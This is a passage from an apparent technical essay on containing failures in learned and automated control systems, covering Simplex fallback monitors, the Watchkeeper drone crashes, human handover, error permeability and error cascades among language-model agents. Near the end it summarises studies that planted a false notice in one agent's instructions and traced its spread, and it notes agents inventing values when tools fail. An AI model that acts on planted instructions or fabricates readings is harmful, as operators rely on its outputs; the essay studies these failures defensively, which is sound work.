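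The plan complied with the international format, so a format check would have passed it. NATS had required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed part of the necessary logic when writing the code. This combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans the system had already processed.

The primary computer disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to avoid sending a corrupt route to the controllers. The backup computer took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also disconnected itself. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which would have helped against a fire or a power cut but not against a fault in their shared software.

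Staff then had to enter plans by hand, which cut capacity from about 800 plans an hour to 60. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million, but it caused no reported safety incidents. NATS accurately described both computers as having entered a "fail-safe mode".

Restarting the computers didn't help. The message switch that supplied the plans kept each one in a queue until the receiving computer had finished with it, so the switch sent the same plan again every time the connection came back. On the Yorktown, the zero probably persisted through restarts in a similar way. According to NATS' timeline, engineers called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the company had told them how to isolate the plan, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

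The review panel argued that the system should have been able to quarantine such a plan. NATS replied that the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and Frequentis Comsoft added that a missing plan can corrupt later messages that update it. These are good reasons not to discard a plan silently, but once the backup had failed on the same message within seconds of the primary, the message was the most likely cause. The switch could have held that plan and any updates to it, raised an alarm and sent the next plan. If the next plan had also caused a failure, stopping everything would have been reasonable. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary.

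Different software in the backup would also have helped. NATS uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that the main obstacle elsewhere is the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second version. A learned agent's fallback is usually much simpler than the agent, so the second version should cost less. The fallback should not be a smaller network trained on the same data, and it should not depend on the agent's perception model. A fallback that brakes in its lane doesn't need to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, so an error in those labels can't affect it.

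### Too cautious, and about the wrong things

A common objection to Simplex is that the fallback takes over too often and wastes the agent's abilities. If the designer always assumes a slippery road, the system must switch to the fallback 23 metres before an obstacle instead of 13, even when the road is dry.

Bansal and colleagues measured this drawback in a simulator. They put an obstacle in the lane next to the car's and made the learned system miss it. The car could pass safely, and without a safety layer it finished all ten runs. With an earlier Simplex design, which ignored lanes, the car braked to a halt and finished only one. When the safety layer could use the learned system's lane markings, the car finished seven. It never hit the obstacle in any of these tests. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car collided every time without a safety layer and stopped with either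 one.

The improvement from one run to seven depends on correct lane markings, which Bansal and colleagues assume. They argue that a car with false lane markings is already in danger, with or without this change. That is reasonable, but they also calculate that the new design is somewhat more likely to fail than the old one when lane and obstacle detection fail together.

A monitor can also check for too few kinds of fault. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a simulated car with faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only for dangerous driving detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted progress on the mission raised the completion rate to 73 percent.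 When a pretrained neural network chose the manoeuvres, the car completed 28 percent of its missions without a monitor, 25 percent with the driving-safety monitor and 75 percent with the mission monitor.

A learned agent that receives a false destination from a database may drive there safely, and the usual Simplex monitor will not switch to the fallback controller. The designer has to specify every kind of harm that the monitor should prevent.

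In all 30 runs that failed despite the mission monitor, the fallback had taken over but couldn't recover the mission. It could only slow down and follow its lane, which wasn't enough in dense traffic or after a late detection. Tsai and Hariri hadn't calculated a recoverable set for this fallback, so their monitor could switch to it too late for it to help.

On missions without faults, the monitor rejected between 1 and 11 percent of acceptable commands. The rate varied with how far ahead the monitor predicted, but showed no clear trend. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six runs per setting, so these percentages are rough.

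### When the monitor depends on the same sensors

The more serious objection is that a monitor can't protect a machine from a false measurement if the monitor relies on that measurement too. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its distance sensor reads 10 metres too far. If the monitor switches to the fallback at a reading of 13 metres, the wall is only 3 metres away. The brakes need 0.3 seconds to act, and the car covers the 3 metres in that time. It hits the wall at full speed, even though the monitor and the fallback worked as designed.

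Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that no sensor fails and leave sensor failures to other methods, but they show why shared inputs are dangerous. Their safety layer must not use the output of any learned component that the monitored obstacle detector also depends on, such as a program that cleans up the images first. Suppose both that program and the detector are faulty. A safety layer that is independent of them prevents the fault from affecting the car, but one that uses the cleaned-up images might inherit the fault, say with a probability of 20 percent. If an undetected obstacle then leads to a bad manoeuvre half the time, the probability of failure rises from zero to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent. A raw sensor that supplies both the detector and the safety layer creates the same problem, and the proof avoids it only by assuming that the sensor works.

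At Hill, a monitor that used the same air data as the control laws would have accepted the false angle of attack. A monitor with its own motion sensors might have detected that the jet wasn't responding as the on-board model predicted, though perhaps too late to save an aircraft so close to the ground.

Better status reports would help too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for systems that contain large general-purpose models, and recommends that each component report an unknown or degraded status instead of silently passing on a doubtful result. On the F-35, such reports about the right-hand probe could have let other software count how often the data source changed and stop the switching.

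Designers can allow for small sensor errors by enlarging the margin. If the distance reading may be wrong by up to 2 metres, the car should brake at a reading of 15 metres instead of 13. This makes the system more cautious, and it doesn't help if the sensor is stuck at 40 metres, because that reading would never trigger the switch. To catch a stuck sensor, the monitor needs a second sensor of a different kind, or at least a check that the reading shrinks as the car approaches.

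Once the monitor detects that the sensor has failed, the recoverable set also determines how long the car may continue without it. If the last good reading showed a stationary obstacle 40 metres away and the car keeps to 10 metres per second, it can travel 27 metres from the point of that reading before it has to brake. The sensor therefore has 2.7 seconds to recover, minus the time since its last good reading and the time until the next check.

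## Handing the problem to a human operator

When the automatic fallback runs out of options, many designs hand the problem to a person. That person acts as another fallback controller and needs enough time, a correct understanding of the fault, and controls that still work. If a car can drive safely for 2.7 seconds without its distance sensor, it could brake by itself in that time, but a driver who had been looking elsewhere would hardly have found out what was wrong.

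As with an automatic stop, the whole handover has to finish before harm occurs. That includes the time the person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act, and the time the machine needs to respond.

Giving a human operator more time helps little if the right information doesn't arrive during it. The F-35 pilot at Hill had seven seconds between the first warning and ejecting. The pilot at Eielson had a 50-minute call with engineers, but nobody on the call used the newsletter that described the danger.

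Handing over only part of a task can make the operator more likely to miss faults. In trials of fault warnings during landing approaches, pilots who steered one axis by hand while the autopilot handled the rest were worse at detecting faults than pilots who only monitored the autopilot. When a first failure forced pilots to share control in this way, they often missed the second. The trials also indicated that the last 100 feet (30 metres) of descent, which take an airliner roughly eight seconds, leave too little time for a complicated decision about whether to land.

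### How Watchkeeper's software detected a landing

The British Army's Watchkeeper is an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. Its crew sits in a ground station and sends commands such as "land", but only the onboard computer moves the control surfaces. Two Watchkeepers crashed, in 2014 and 2015, because the computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains why the computer had to work this out by inference. An early prototype had a switch on the main landing gear, but similar switches had sometimes failed on an older drone, and rough landing strips could damage them. Thales UK, the main contractor, replaced the switch with software. The nose gear kept a switch, but it only stopped the laser and radar from operating on the ground. The software detected a landing in four steps:

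1. If the laser altimeters read less than one metre for a tenth of a second, the software started looking for a touchdown.
2. It registered a touchdown when a value calculated from the aircraft's motion stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second.
3. It checked whether the aircraft had bounced, and if so waited for the bounce to end.
4. It recorded the aircraft as "on ground". Once the approach reached the point where the aircraft levels off, seven metres up, the tail then pushed the nose down to give the front wheel grip for steering.

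The value in the second step was

change in vertical acceleration (m/s²) − pitch rate (degrees per second).

The touchdown formula subtracts pitch rate from the change in acceleration, although the two have different units, and sets no separate condition on either. An aircraft that lowers its nose fast enough in flight can therefore pass the test without any upward push from a runway. In a real landing, the main wheels push the aircraft up while its nose drops, so a change in acceleration of +3 and a pitch rate of −5 would give 3 − (−5) = 8, which counts as a touchdown. An aircraft that lowers its nose sharply in flight might have a change of −4 and a pitch rate of −12, which also gives 8.

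To protect against mistakes, the designers programmed the software to abandon the landing and climb away if the aircraft was not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the first step. About twenty other conditions also triggered an abort, such as altimeters that disagreed or a position too far from the approach path. The crew could switch off some of these aborts one at a time, or all of them at once with a command called Master Override.

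### West Wales, 2014

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was landing a Watchkeeper at West Wales Airport because thunderstorms were forecast. FlightGlobal, quoting the official inquiry, reports that the crew worried about how the laser altimeters would perform over a wet runway. The software would have aborted the landing if it detected a height discrepancy, so the crew overrode that check and then selected Master Override.

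Besides changing the aborts, Master Override changed when the software began looking for a touchdown. If the software rejected the laser altimeters late in the approach, it started looking at 20 metres instead of one, to allow for errors in the GPS height. This left much more time in which turbulence could register as a landing. A gust did, and the aircraft dived into the ground from a height of three to five metres.

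The crew's display wrongly showed that the aircraft had landed, and they had no time to intervene. They learned of the crash from a radio call on the airport tower's frequency and then tried to cut the engine, which had no effect.

The inquiry into this loss found that the landing logic's sequence had worked as designed but not as intended. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* also covers this finding. As at Hill, the program had followed its specification, so there was no broken part to repair. A trained network has no such specification of its inner steps, so engineers can compare its behaviour only with what they intended, which they have to state clearly enough to test.

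### Boscombe Down, 2015

The second crash happened on 2 November 2015 at Boscombe Down in southern England, at the end of a training flight in fog. Before the first approach, the crew selected the override for ground-proximity warnings, following the procedure for low cloud on their reference cards. The laser altimeters then measured the distance to the cloud just below the aircraft and read less than one metre. The software started checking for a touchdown at about 110 metres, didn't detect the aircraft rolling within 2.8 seconds, and aborted the landing. The same thing happened on the second approach. Both times the crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

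That timeout had no individual override, so Master Override was the only way to land despite it. The crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected Master Override.

| Time | Height | Event on the third approach |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 110 m | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the software starts looking for a touchdown |
| 15:49:47.2 | | The aircraft lowers its nose to join the approach path, and the software registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
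| 15:49:48.8 | | The 2.8 seconds run out, but Master Override blocks the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 99 m | The software records the aircraft as "on ground" |
| 15:50:25.5 | 41 m | The software finds the altimeter readings inconsistent and rejects both altimeters |
| 15:50:46.5 | 7 m | The tail pushes the nose down |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 m | The aircraft hits the runway, 35° nose down |

The dive lasted about a second and a half, too short for the crew to react, but the false "on ground" record had existed for 57 seconds before it. A manual abort still worked under Master Override, and any abort reset the record to "in air", so pressing one button during those 57 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft. The crew did not know that the computer had sensed a touchdown. Their screen had briefly shown "Air Jump", the software's term for a bounce, but they could have inferred the touchdown from it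 only if they knew the landing logic.

The software also kept its "on ground" conclusion after it stopped trusting the altimeters at 41 metres, although their readings had first led to that conclusion. A language-model agent can make the same mistake, because its earlier conclusions remain in its text history. Software that rejects an input should therefore also withdraw, or at least recheck, whatever it inferred from that input.

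Comparing the laser readings with another height measurement would have caught the false readings at the start. The aircraft had both GPS and barometric height, and the Defence Safety Authority criticised the software for not checking the laser readings against them when it first used the lasers. According to the manufacturer, the lasers worked up to 80 metres at most, so at 110 metres they could not have been measuring the distance to the runway.

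### Why the crew removed the protection

The crew overrode a safety feature that had worked twice. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) called the decision premature, because the crew could have waited for better weather or asked for advice. The inquiry's figures for fuel load and consumption imply that the aircraft could have stayed up for about another seven hours. But the crew had reasons to land soon. It was going to be dark within 90 minutes of the first approach, and neither the crew nor the ground team was familiar with night landings. The captain also felt pressure to land in the time slot, although no other aircraft was due to use the airfield.

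The crew's documents were also misleading. They wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft and gave no cloud or visibility limits for landing. Thales UK had applied a cloud limit at West Wales since 2013 but had not told the Army's operators at Boscombe Down. The reference cards included a procedure for landing in low cloud, and the inquiry found that this made the crew regard such a landing as normal. A known defect had also swapped two of the individual overrides.

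Investigators had also given the organisation safety advice about the landing software after the 2014 crash. The Ministry of Defence's project team treated the advice as a matter of the aircraft's capability rather than safety, partly because a crash would probably happen on the runway and partly because the team thought the same weather was unlikely to recur. Thales UK suggested several remedies, including a physical switch and changes to touchdown detection under Master Override. It then waited for the project team, which was waiting for the inquiry's report.

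A gust triggered the false touchdown in 2014, and a normal manoeuvre triggered it in 2015. Watching for the known trigger would not have prevented the second crash, but changing the logic could have prevented both. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, relaying the panel's view that flying with the flawed logic "still carries an undefined safety risk". Garwood added in the inquiry report that, even with the manufacturers' help, the panel never understood the logic well enough to say whether other triggers existed. If investigators with months to study conventional software couldn't predict when it would fail, a crew flying an approach can't be expected to predict when a large neural network will.

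A physical switch would have helped in both crashes, since nothing was pressing on the wheels. But the iced struts at Eielson showed that a switch isn't enough on its own, so the software should also require a matching height reading.

### The losses of 2017

Two more Watchkeepers were lost in early 2017 while operating from West Wales Airport. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry into the Loss of Watchkeeper Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019) covers the loss on 3 February, and *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers the one on 24 March. According to Janes, the two reports revealed shortcomings in the flight-control system and in the aircraft's ability to operate in cold weather.

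Ice in the *pitot probes* is a good example of a cold-weather fault that can mislead both software and crew. A pitot probe faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The computer subtracts the pressure of the still air around the aircraft and calculates

airspeed = √(2 × pressure difference ÷ air density).

Suppose ice seals the probe of an aircraft flying at 65 knots near sea level and traps the pressure inside. If the aircraft climbs 50 metres, the outside pressure falls by about 600 pascals, but the trapped pressure stays the same. The calculated airspeed rises to about 89 knots, although the true speed hasn't changed. Software that tries to hold 65 knots will then slow the aircraft, perhaps until the wings no longer produce enough lift. An alert that reported only "airspeed high" would encourage the crew to slow it further.

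Watchkeeper has two pitot probes of different makes, which protects against a defect in one design. But both fly through the same cold, wet air, so ice can cause both to fail. GPS speed, corrected for wind, could reveal a large airspeed error.

Lt. Gen. Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper aircraft worked. Janes reports that he also accused them of "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper". The criticism about complexity also fits the 2015 crash, in which the crew had to choose among many overrides after seeing the software's assessment for only two seconds.

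### What an alert should say

A useful alert shows the operator which input the system has flagged as unreliable, what the system is using instead, and what it can no longer do. "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" only named a timer in the program, so the crew had to guess why the timer had run out.

| Part of the alert | What it could have said at Boscombe Down |
|---|---|
| Distrusted input | Laser altimeters read under 1 m, GPS height is 110 m |
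| Now using | GPS height only |
| Lost ability | Cannot detect touchdown reliably in cloud |
| Safe choice | Hold or divert, and do not use Master Override |

The software could have produced such an alert only if it had compared the two heights, so a good alert depends on a good input check. The fourth row does more than describe the fault, but is worth including when designers know an obvious response is dangerous.

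Alerts have to be shorter when operators have less time to respond. Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* lists two messages about automatic landing. "NO LAND 3" means that the system has a fault but can still land safely, and "NO AUTOLAND" means that it can't land automatically. Neither message identifies the faulty part. That is reasonable during an approach, when pilots mainly need to know whether they have to land the aircraft themselves, as long as they can find the cause elsewhere when they have time.

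Ordinary code should compose alerts to the operator from the results of the input checks. A language-model agent could write more readable alerts, but such agents sometimes invent a value or a reason when a tool fails, and an operator under pressure has no way to tell that this has happened. The agent can still answer the operator's questions afterwards, provided the original readings stay on screen beside its answers.

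The display should also show the system's estimate of its own state, even when the system has detected no fault. A permanent line reading "on ground, height 99 m" would have let the Boscombe Down crew spot a contradiction that no alarm covered.

### A person ends a test flight

A human fallback worked better in a drone accident on 11 December 2025. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a short report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) based on the pilot's account, describes a test flight over the military training area on Salisbury Plain. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control, and the drone crossed its *geofence*, the virtual boundary it was supposed to stay within. The operator tried but failed to restore accurate navigation. After confirming that the drone wasn't over a populated area, the operator ended the flight. The drone dropped vertically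 and was damaged beyond repair.

The fault was in a new module that handled navigation by camera. The module also contained the logic for switching to other sources such as GPS, so the fault disabled the fallback too. The company couldn't determine whether hardware or software caused the fault. It has since put fallback logic into the flight control system, outside the module, and added a clear alert to the pilot's screen for abnormal position data.

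Moving the logic out of the component is the right repair, because a failed component can't be relied on to decide when it should no longer be used. The same applies to a learned navigation system that decides when to trust its camera. The alert should save time, since the pilot won't have to infer a navigation fault from the drone's behaviour.

The operator succeeded because one simple command still worked when the others no longer helped, and because the drone stayed away from people long enough for someone to check where it was. The onboard computer could not have safely checked this using the position from the faulty module. Even so, the company concluded that it needed clearer termination procedures, briefed before each flight, and better emergency training for its pilots.

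### When to ask and when to act

Some people hold that a machine should always ask a person before it takes a serious step, a principle that also appears in rules on operator input for weapons. The best argument for it is that people often know things the machine doesn't, such as who is on the ground below. They can also notice when the whole situation makes no sense, which a learned agent may miss outside its training data. A person who gives the order can also be held responsible for it.

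The argument against relying on an operator is that some failures, such as the dive at Boscombe Down, leave no time to ask one. The radio link can also fail, and then nobody can answer. Watchkeeper's designers planned for this. If commands from the ground stop, the aircraft follows a stored procedure that eventually takes it to an emergency landing site.

A simple calculation separates the two kinds of case. Let m be the probability that the machine decides wrongly by itself, h the probability that it does so after asking a person, W the cost of a wrong decision and D the cost of the delay. Asking is worthwhile if

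(m − h) × W > D.

Suppose the machine would be wrong 10 percent of the time alone and 2 percent with a person's help, and each wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm. Asking then prevents 80 units of harm on average. If each second of delay does 1 unit of harm, the machine can wait up to 80 seconds for an answer without doing more harm than asking prevents. If any delay would certainly cause a crash, it shouldn't ask.

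Handing a problem to a human operator can also make the outcome worse. At Boscombe Down, the software correctly aborted two landings, but its operators then made a worse decision than it had. Asking an operator who misunderstands the situation does harm, however much time there is to answer. Frequent questions also do harm, because the operator will start approving requests without reading them.

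In most cases the machine can take a *holding action*, one that keeps the other options open, and ask the operator what to do next. Watchkeeper's automatic abort was a good example. The aircraft climbed away, flew to a safe point and left the next decision to the crew. However, its message was uninformative, and the override removed every protection at once. At Boscombe Down, the override was chosen before the first approach and stayed on for all three. A better override would switch off one named check for one approach and then expire.

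Close to the ground or in heavy traffic, a machine may have no safe way to wait for an operator. It then has to act alone, but people can still make many of the decisions beforehand. Before a drone takes off, its operator can mark the areas where it may come down, decide how long it may fly without a reliable position estimate, and specify what it should do if nobody answers.

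## Keeping an error from spreading

A fallback controller or a human operator can replace a failed component, but by then the component may have passed its error on. *Containment* means keeping an error inside the component where it arose. In practice, engineers group components into a *containment region* and accept that an error may spoil everything inside it. On a ship with two engines, each engine could have its own region, with its own controller, sensors and copy of the database. An error in one region would then leave the ship with half its power, whereas a single bad entry stopped the Yorktown.

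### Three routes and their barriers

Errors cross these boundaries through resources, data or designs that the regions share.

| What the regions share | How an error spreads | Main barrier | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, processor time, network | One program uses or damages what another needs | Partitions and network guardians | Wrong values sent on time |
| Data | Other components act on a wrong value | Checks at interfaces | Wrong values that look normal |
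| Design | Identical copies fail on the same input | Design diversity | Mistakes in the common specification |

*Partitioning in space* gives each program its own area of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside it. *Partitioning in time* gives each program a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. Suppose a processor runs a 50-millisecond cycle, with an engine controller in the first 30 milliseconds and a learned agent in the last 20. If the agent needs 35 milliseconds and nothing stops it, the controller starts its next cycle 15 milliseconds late. With partitioning, the scheduler suspends the agent at the end of its slot and the controller starts on time. The agent finishes in the next cycle, 65 milliseconds after it began. The drawbacks are this delay and the processor time that goes unused whenever a program doesn't need its whole slot.

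An agent can slow the controller even when the two have separate memory areas, because they may still share a connection to the memory chips, and a neural network moves a lot of data over it. Spotorno and colleagues warn that separate, frozen models don't by themselves establish what car standards call freedom from interference. The designer also has to analyse timing, memory, communication and other shared resources.

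On a network, the typical resource fault is a *babbling* unit, which transmits constantly and crowds out other units. A *network guardian* is a separate circuit that connects the unit to the network only during the unit's scheduled slot. The guardian has its own copy of the transmission schedule and its own clock, because a fault in a shared clock could make both the unit and the guardian fail. On networks without fixed slots, a switch can do a similar job by dropping messages that a unit sends above a set rate.

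A language-model agent can cause harm by repeating a reasonable request each time it gets no answer. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the communication between such agents and found that retries consistently delivered the same request twice. If the request is "open the valve 10 percent further", the valve opens by 20 percent in total. The command should state the target ("set the valve to 40 percent"), so that repeating it has no further effect.

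Guardians don't check content, so they don't stop a unit that sends one wrong value per second, on schedule. Checks at the interface between components have to catch those values. *FastFlip* (2024), a method for injecting errors into programs, classes crashes, timeouts, misformatted outputs and clearly out-of-range outputs as detectable. It classes everything else as silent corruption and records its size. Even careful tests can miss small corruptions. In *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection* (2026), a fault in one parallel process of a chemistry program spread to the next module and shifted its energies by around one part in a billion, below the tolerance of ordinary regression tests. A shift that small may be harmless, but the tests could not have shown that the error had spread between modules.

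*Design diversity*, meaning the use of components that do the same job in different ways, guards against faults in a shared design. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite operating experience with digital controls in which the main common-cause concern was software faults present in every identical copy, and diversity was the established defence. A second version costs money, and the two versions can differ less than they appear to. For instance, two engines with different controllers lose much of their protection if one faulty update reaches both on the same night, so it makes sense to update one engine first and wait before updating the other.

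### Error permeability

The *error permeability* of a component is the probability that an error in its input leads to an error in its output. It is low for a component that ignores or corrects most bad inputs, and 1 for a component that passes on every error.

Consider a smoothing filter, a learned estimator and an engine controller in a row, with permeabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The share of errors that get through the whole chain is

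0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or about 65 percent. A check on one link that stops 95 percent of the errors reaching it cuts this to 0.648 × 0.05, or about 3 percent. The position of the check makes no difference to that final figure, but it matters a great deal to the components on the way:

| Position of the check | Errors reaching the estimator | Errors reaching the controller | Errors leaving the chain |
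|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 72% | 65% |
| After the filter | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| After the estimator | 90% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| After the controller | 90% | 72% | 3.2% |

An early check is usually better, especially if the estimator stores what it receives. But it can't catch errors that arise later in the chain, so the last component before the machine needs a check too.

*Software Architecture Metrics* (2019), a review, describes a refinement that includes the probability that a component sends a message at all, since an error can spread only through messages that are sent. Permeability also depends on the input. *Estimating Maximum Error Impact in Dynamic Data-driven Applications* (2016), which builds on work by Jhumka, Hiller and Suri on errors passing between software modules, found that the impact of an error in the same task varied widely with the data. A single permeability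 value for a component is therefore an average over the inputs tested.

Multiplying also assumes that every error has the same chance of being caught. If half of the errors look normal and the check misses all of them but stops 95 percent of the rest, the share leaving the chain is 0.648 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 34 percent. A second check of the same type would hardly help, because it would miss the same half.

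### Wrong outputs that look normal

Learned agents produce many errors of this sort. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) point out that a learned component's output can be dangerous even when it is accurate. They sort dangerous outputs by whether the developers expected such behaviour and whether the output was accurate.

In one of their examples, a car's perception model correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but roadworks have made that marking invalid, so the car drifts into the next lane. In another, a drone learns to avoid collisions by banking left, which works well until it meets an aircraft head-on. The rules of the air require both to bank right, so the drone turns into the other aircraft's path. An interface check on the distance or the bank angle would not detect the error in either case.

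An accurate estimate can still be unsafe to act on. Suppose a distance estimate counts as accurate if it is within 20 centimetres of the truth. If the car has only 10 centimetres to spare, an estimate that is off by 15 centimetres is accurate but unsafe. The check therefore has to take into account what the machine is about to do with the value.

Identical copies of an agent share their weaknesses, and different language models share many of theirs, so adding agents doesn't necessarily add barriers.

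### Errors that persist

In a fast control loop, many errors fade by themselves because new measurements replace old ones. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this for the modules of an automated vehicle. An error in one module raises the rate of errors in the next by

α × exp(−β × t),

where t is the time since the error, α is the immediate effect and β sets how quickly it fades. With β = 2 per second, 14 percent of the effect is left after one second and about 0.25 percent after three.

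A stored error, such as a false value that stays in a language-model agent's conversation history, has a β close to zero. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much wrong material accumulates this way in a group of agents writing software. When someone intervened at step 2, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The count necessarily rises with later intervention because it covers only what accumulated before the correction. It therefore measures how much there is to clean up, but not how hard the agents are to persuade.

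Errors in long-term memory are worse, because clearing the conversation doesn't remove them. An agent might save the note "pressure sensor on pump 2 reads 5 percent high" after a fault. If the crew repairs the sensor the next day but the note remains, the agent could still be subtracting 5 percent from correct readings a month later.

An error can also persist after an agent is replaced if the agent's outputs become training data for the next version. In a simplified case, each new version reproduces the average of its training labels, of which a fraction f are the previous version's estimates and the rest are correct measurements. Each round of retraining then acts as another link in the chain, with permeability f, and after n rounds fⁿ of the original bias remains. After three rounds, 12.5 percent remains if f = 0.5, but about 73 percent remains if f = 0.9.

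Retraining on clean data also has a drawback. Spotorno and colleagues note that one change to a model's parameters can alter its behaviour in many operating conditions, so engineers may have to repeat tests that the old version had passed. They propose a library of smaller models, each frozen after validation for a stated range of conditions. This limits how many conditions a change can affect, though the models still depend on a common program to choose among them.

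### Cascades among language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams measured how errors spread when language-model agents pass work to one another. Xie and colleagues planted one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. They tested six popular frameworks for running groups of agents. In five, every agent eventually used or relied on the notice, even in some groups with a designated reviewer.

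Their model of the spread is close to one for an infection. Let β now be the probability that one agent's message leads a reader to adopt the error, δ the probability that an agent drops it again in a given round, and d the number of agents whose messages each agent reads. While few agents have the error, their number grows if

β × d > δ.

For a group in which agents broadcast to one another, Xie and colleagues estimated β, the rate at which an error passes from one agent to another, at 0.37, and δ, the probability that an agent corrects itself, at 0.025. An error initially spreads when β × d is greater than δ, where d is the number of agents each agent reads. If d is three, β × d is 1.11. Better self-correction alone can't stop the spread, because δ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Something has to reduce β, for example by blocking messages.

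In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They ran 500 chains of two or three models that answered questions on topics such as photosynthesis and black holes, with each model revising the answers before it. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Only 7.3 percent of the claims they tracked from one model to the next became worse. However, the chains' factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, and later models deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2 percent of the claims.

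The most likely explanation for the difference is that the agents could check some facts against general knowledge but not others. A model trained on many texts about photosynthesis can correct another model's mistake about it, but general knowledge can't establish whether a company has moved its data or whether a particular valve is open. Most facts on a machinery network can't be checked this way either, so Xie and colleagues' result is probably the better guide there.

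It also matters how many agents receive the error directly. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of organising agents, with three models, on questions that require several documents. A factual error in a single agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. A shared database on a ship is this kind of input.

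Yu and colleagues also measured something similar to permeability. They estimated how much a change in each agent's input altered its output, and combined these estimates along the workflow. The predicted ranking of how strongly errors spread correlated at 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that ignored the individual agents. The method predicted the ranking more reliably than the amount of spread, so it is better for finding the weakest design than for estimating a failure rate.

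The evidence on which arrangement of agents best withstands faults seems contradictory. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5 percent in a hierarchy, 10.5 percent in a flat group and 23.7 percent in a chain. But in more than 29,000 runs with lost, late, incomplete or corrupted messages, Zhou and colleagues found that a flat group succeeded in 53.0 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3 percent for a chain and 3.2 percent for a hierarchy.

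The results differ because the deciding agents had different evidence to compare. In the earlier experiments, the agent at the top could compare several workers' answers. The supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy had only one worker, so it had nothing to compare. Their flat arrangement had a second path that carried the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent, and that copy was intact because the researchers damaged only the other one. A supervisor can also be the source of an error. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the central agent of two star-shaped groups, it reached every agent, but when they planted it in an outer agent, it reached only 10 to 16 percent of them.

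Zhou and colleagues' results are discouraging for interface checks. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate warning. The share was 76.2 percent when a message was readable but missing some content. In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence.

Changing the structure seems to help more than using a better model. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent of the failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) likewise found that the larger of two models from the same family was no more tolerant of tool faults, and it found some signs that the error handling around the model mattered more. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, which may detect more errors.

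Using fewer agents is sometimes the best way to contain errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations and reported that errors in the agents' working steps multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked independently and 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked their results. Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks that a single agent already solved more than 45 percent of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) argues that without a model of how errors spread, designers are only assuming that redundant agents help.

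### Letting an agent act only through a gate

Some recent work assumes that a learned agent will make errors and tries to keep them from affecting anything important. Grosvenor and colleagues, at the American company MSBAI, describe a system in which learned models may only propose actions. A rules engine checks each important proposal, including its units, against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation then confirms or rejects it. Breaching any one limit blocks the action, however good the proposal is otherwise. This extends the Simplex idea from a single control loop to a hierarchy of agents.

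The strongest results come from airflow simulations, where the share that ran to a valid solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent on 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes. That measures how useful the method is more than how well it contains errors, and parts of the planned reactor application are still research. The principle still seems right, because the calculation ignores the agent's confidence, so an agent can't pass it just by being confident.

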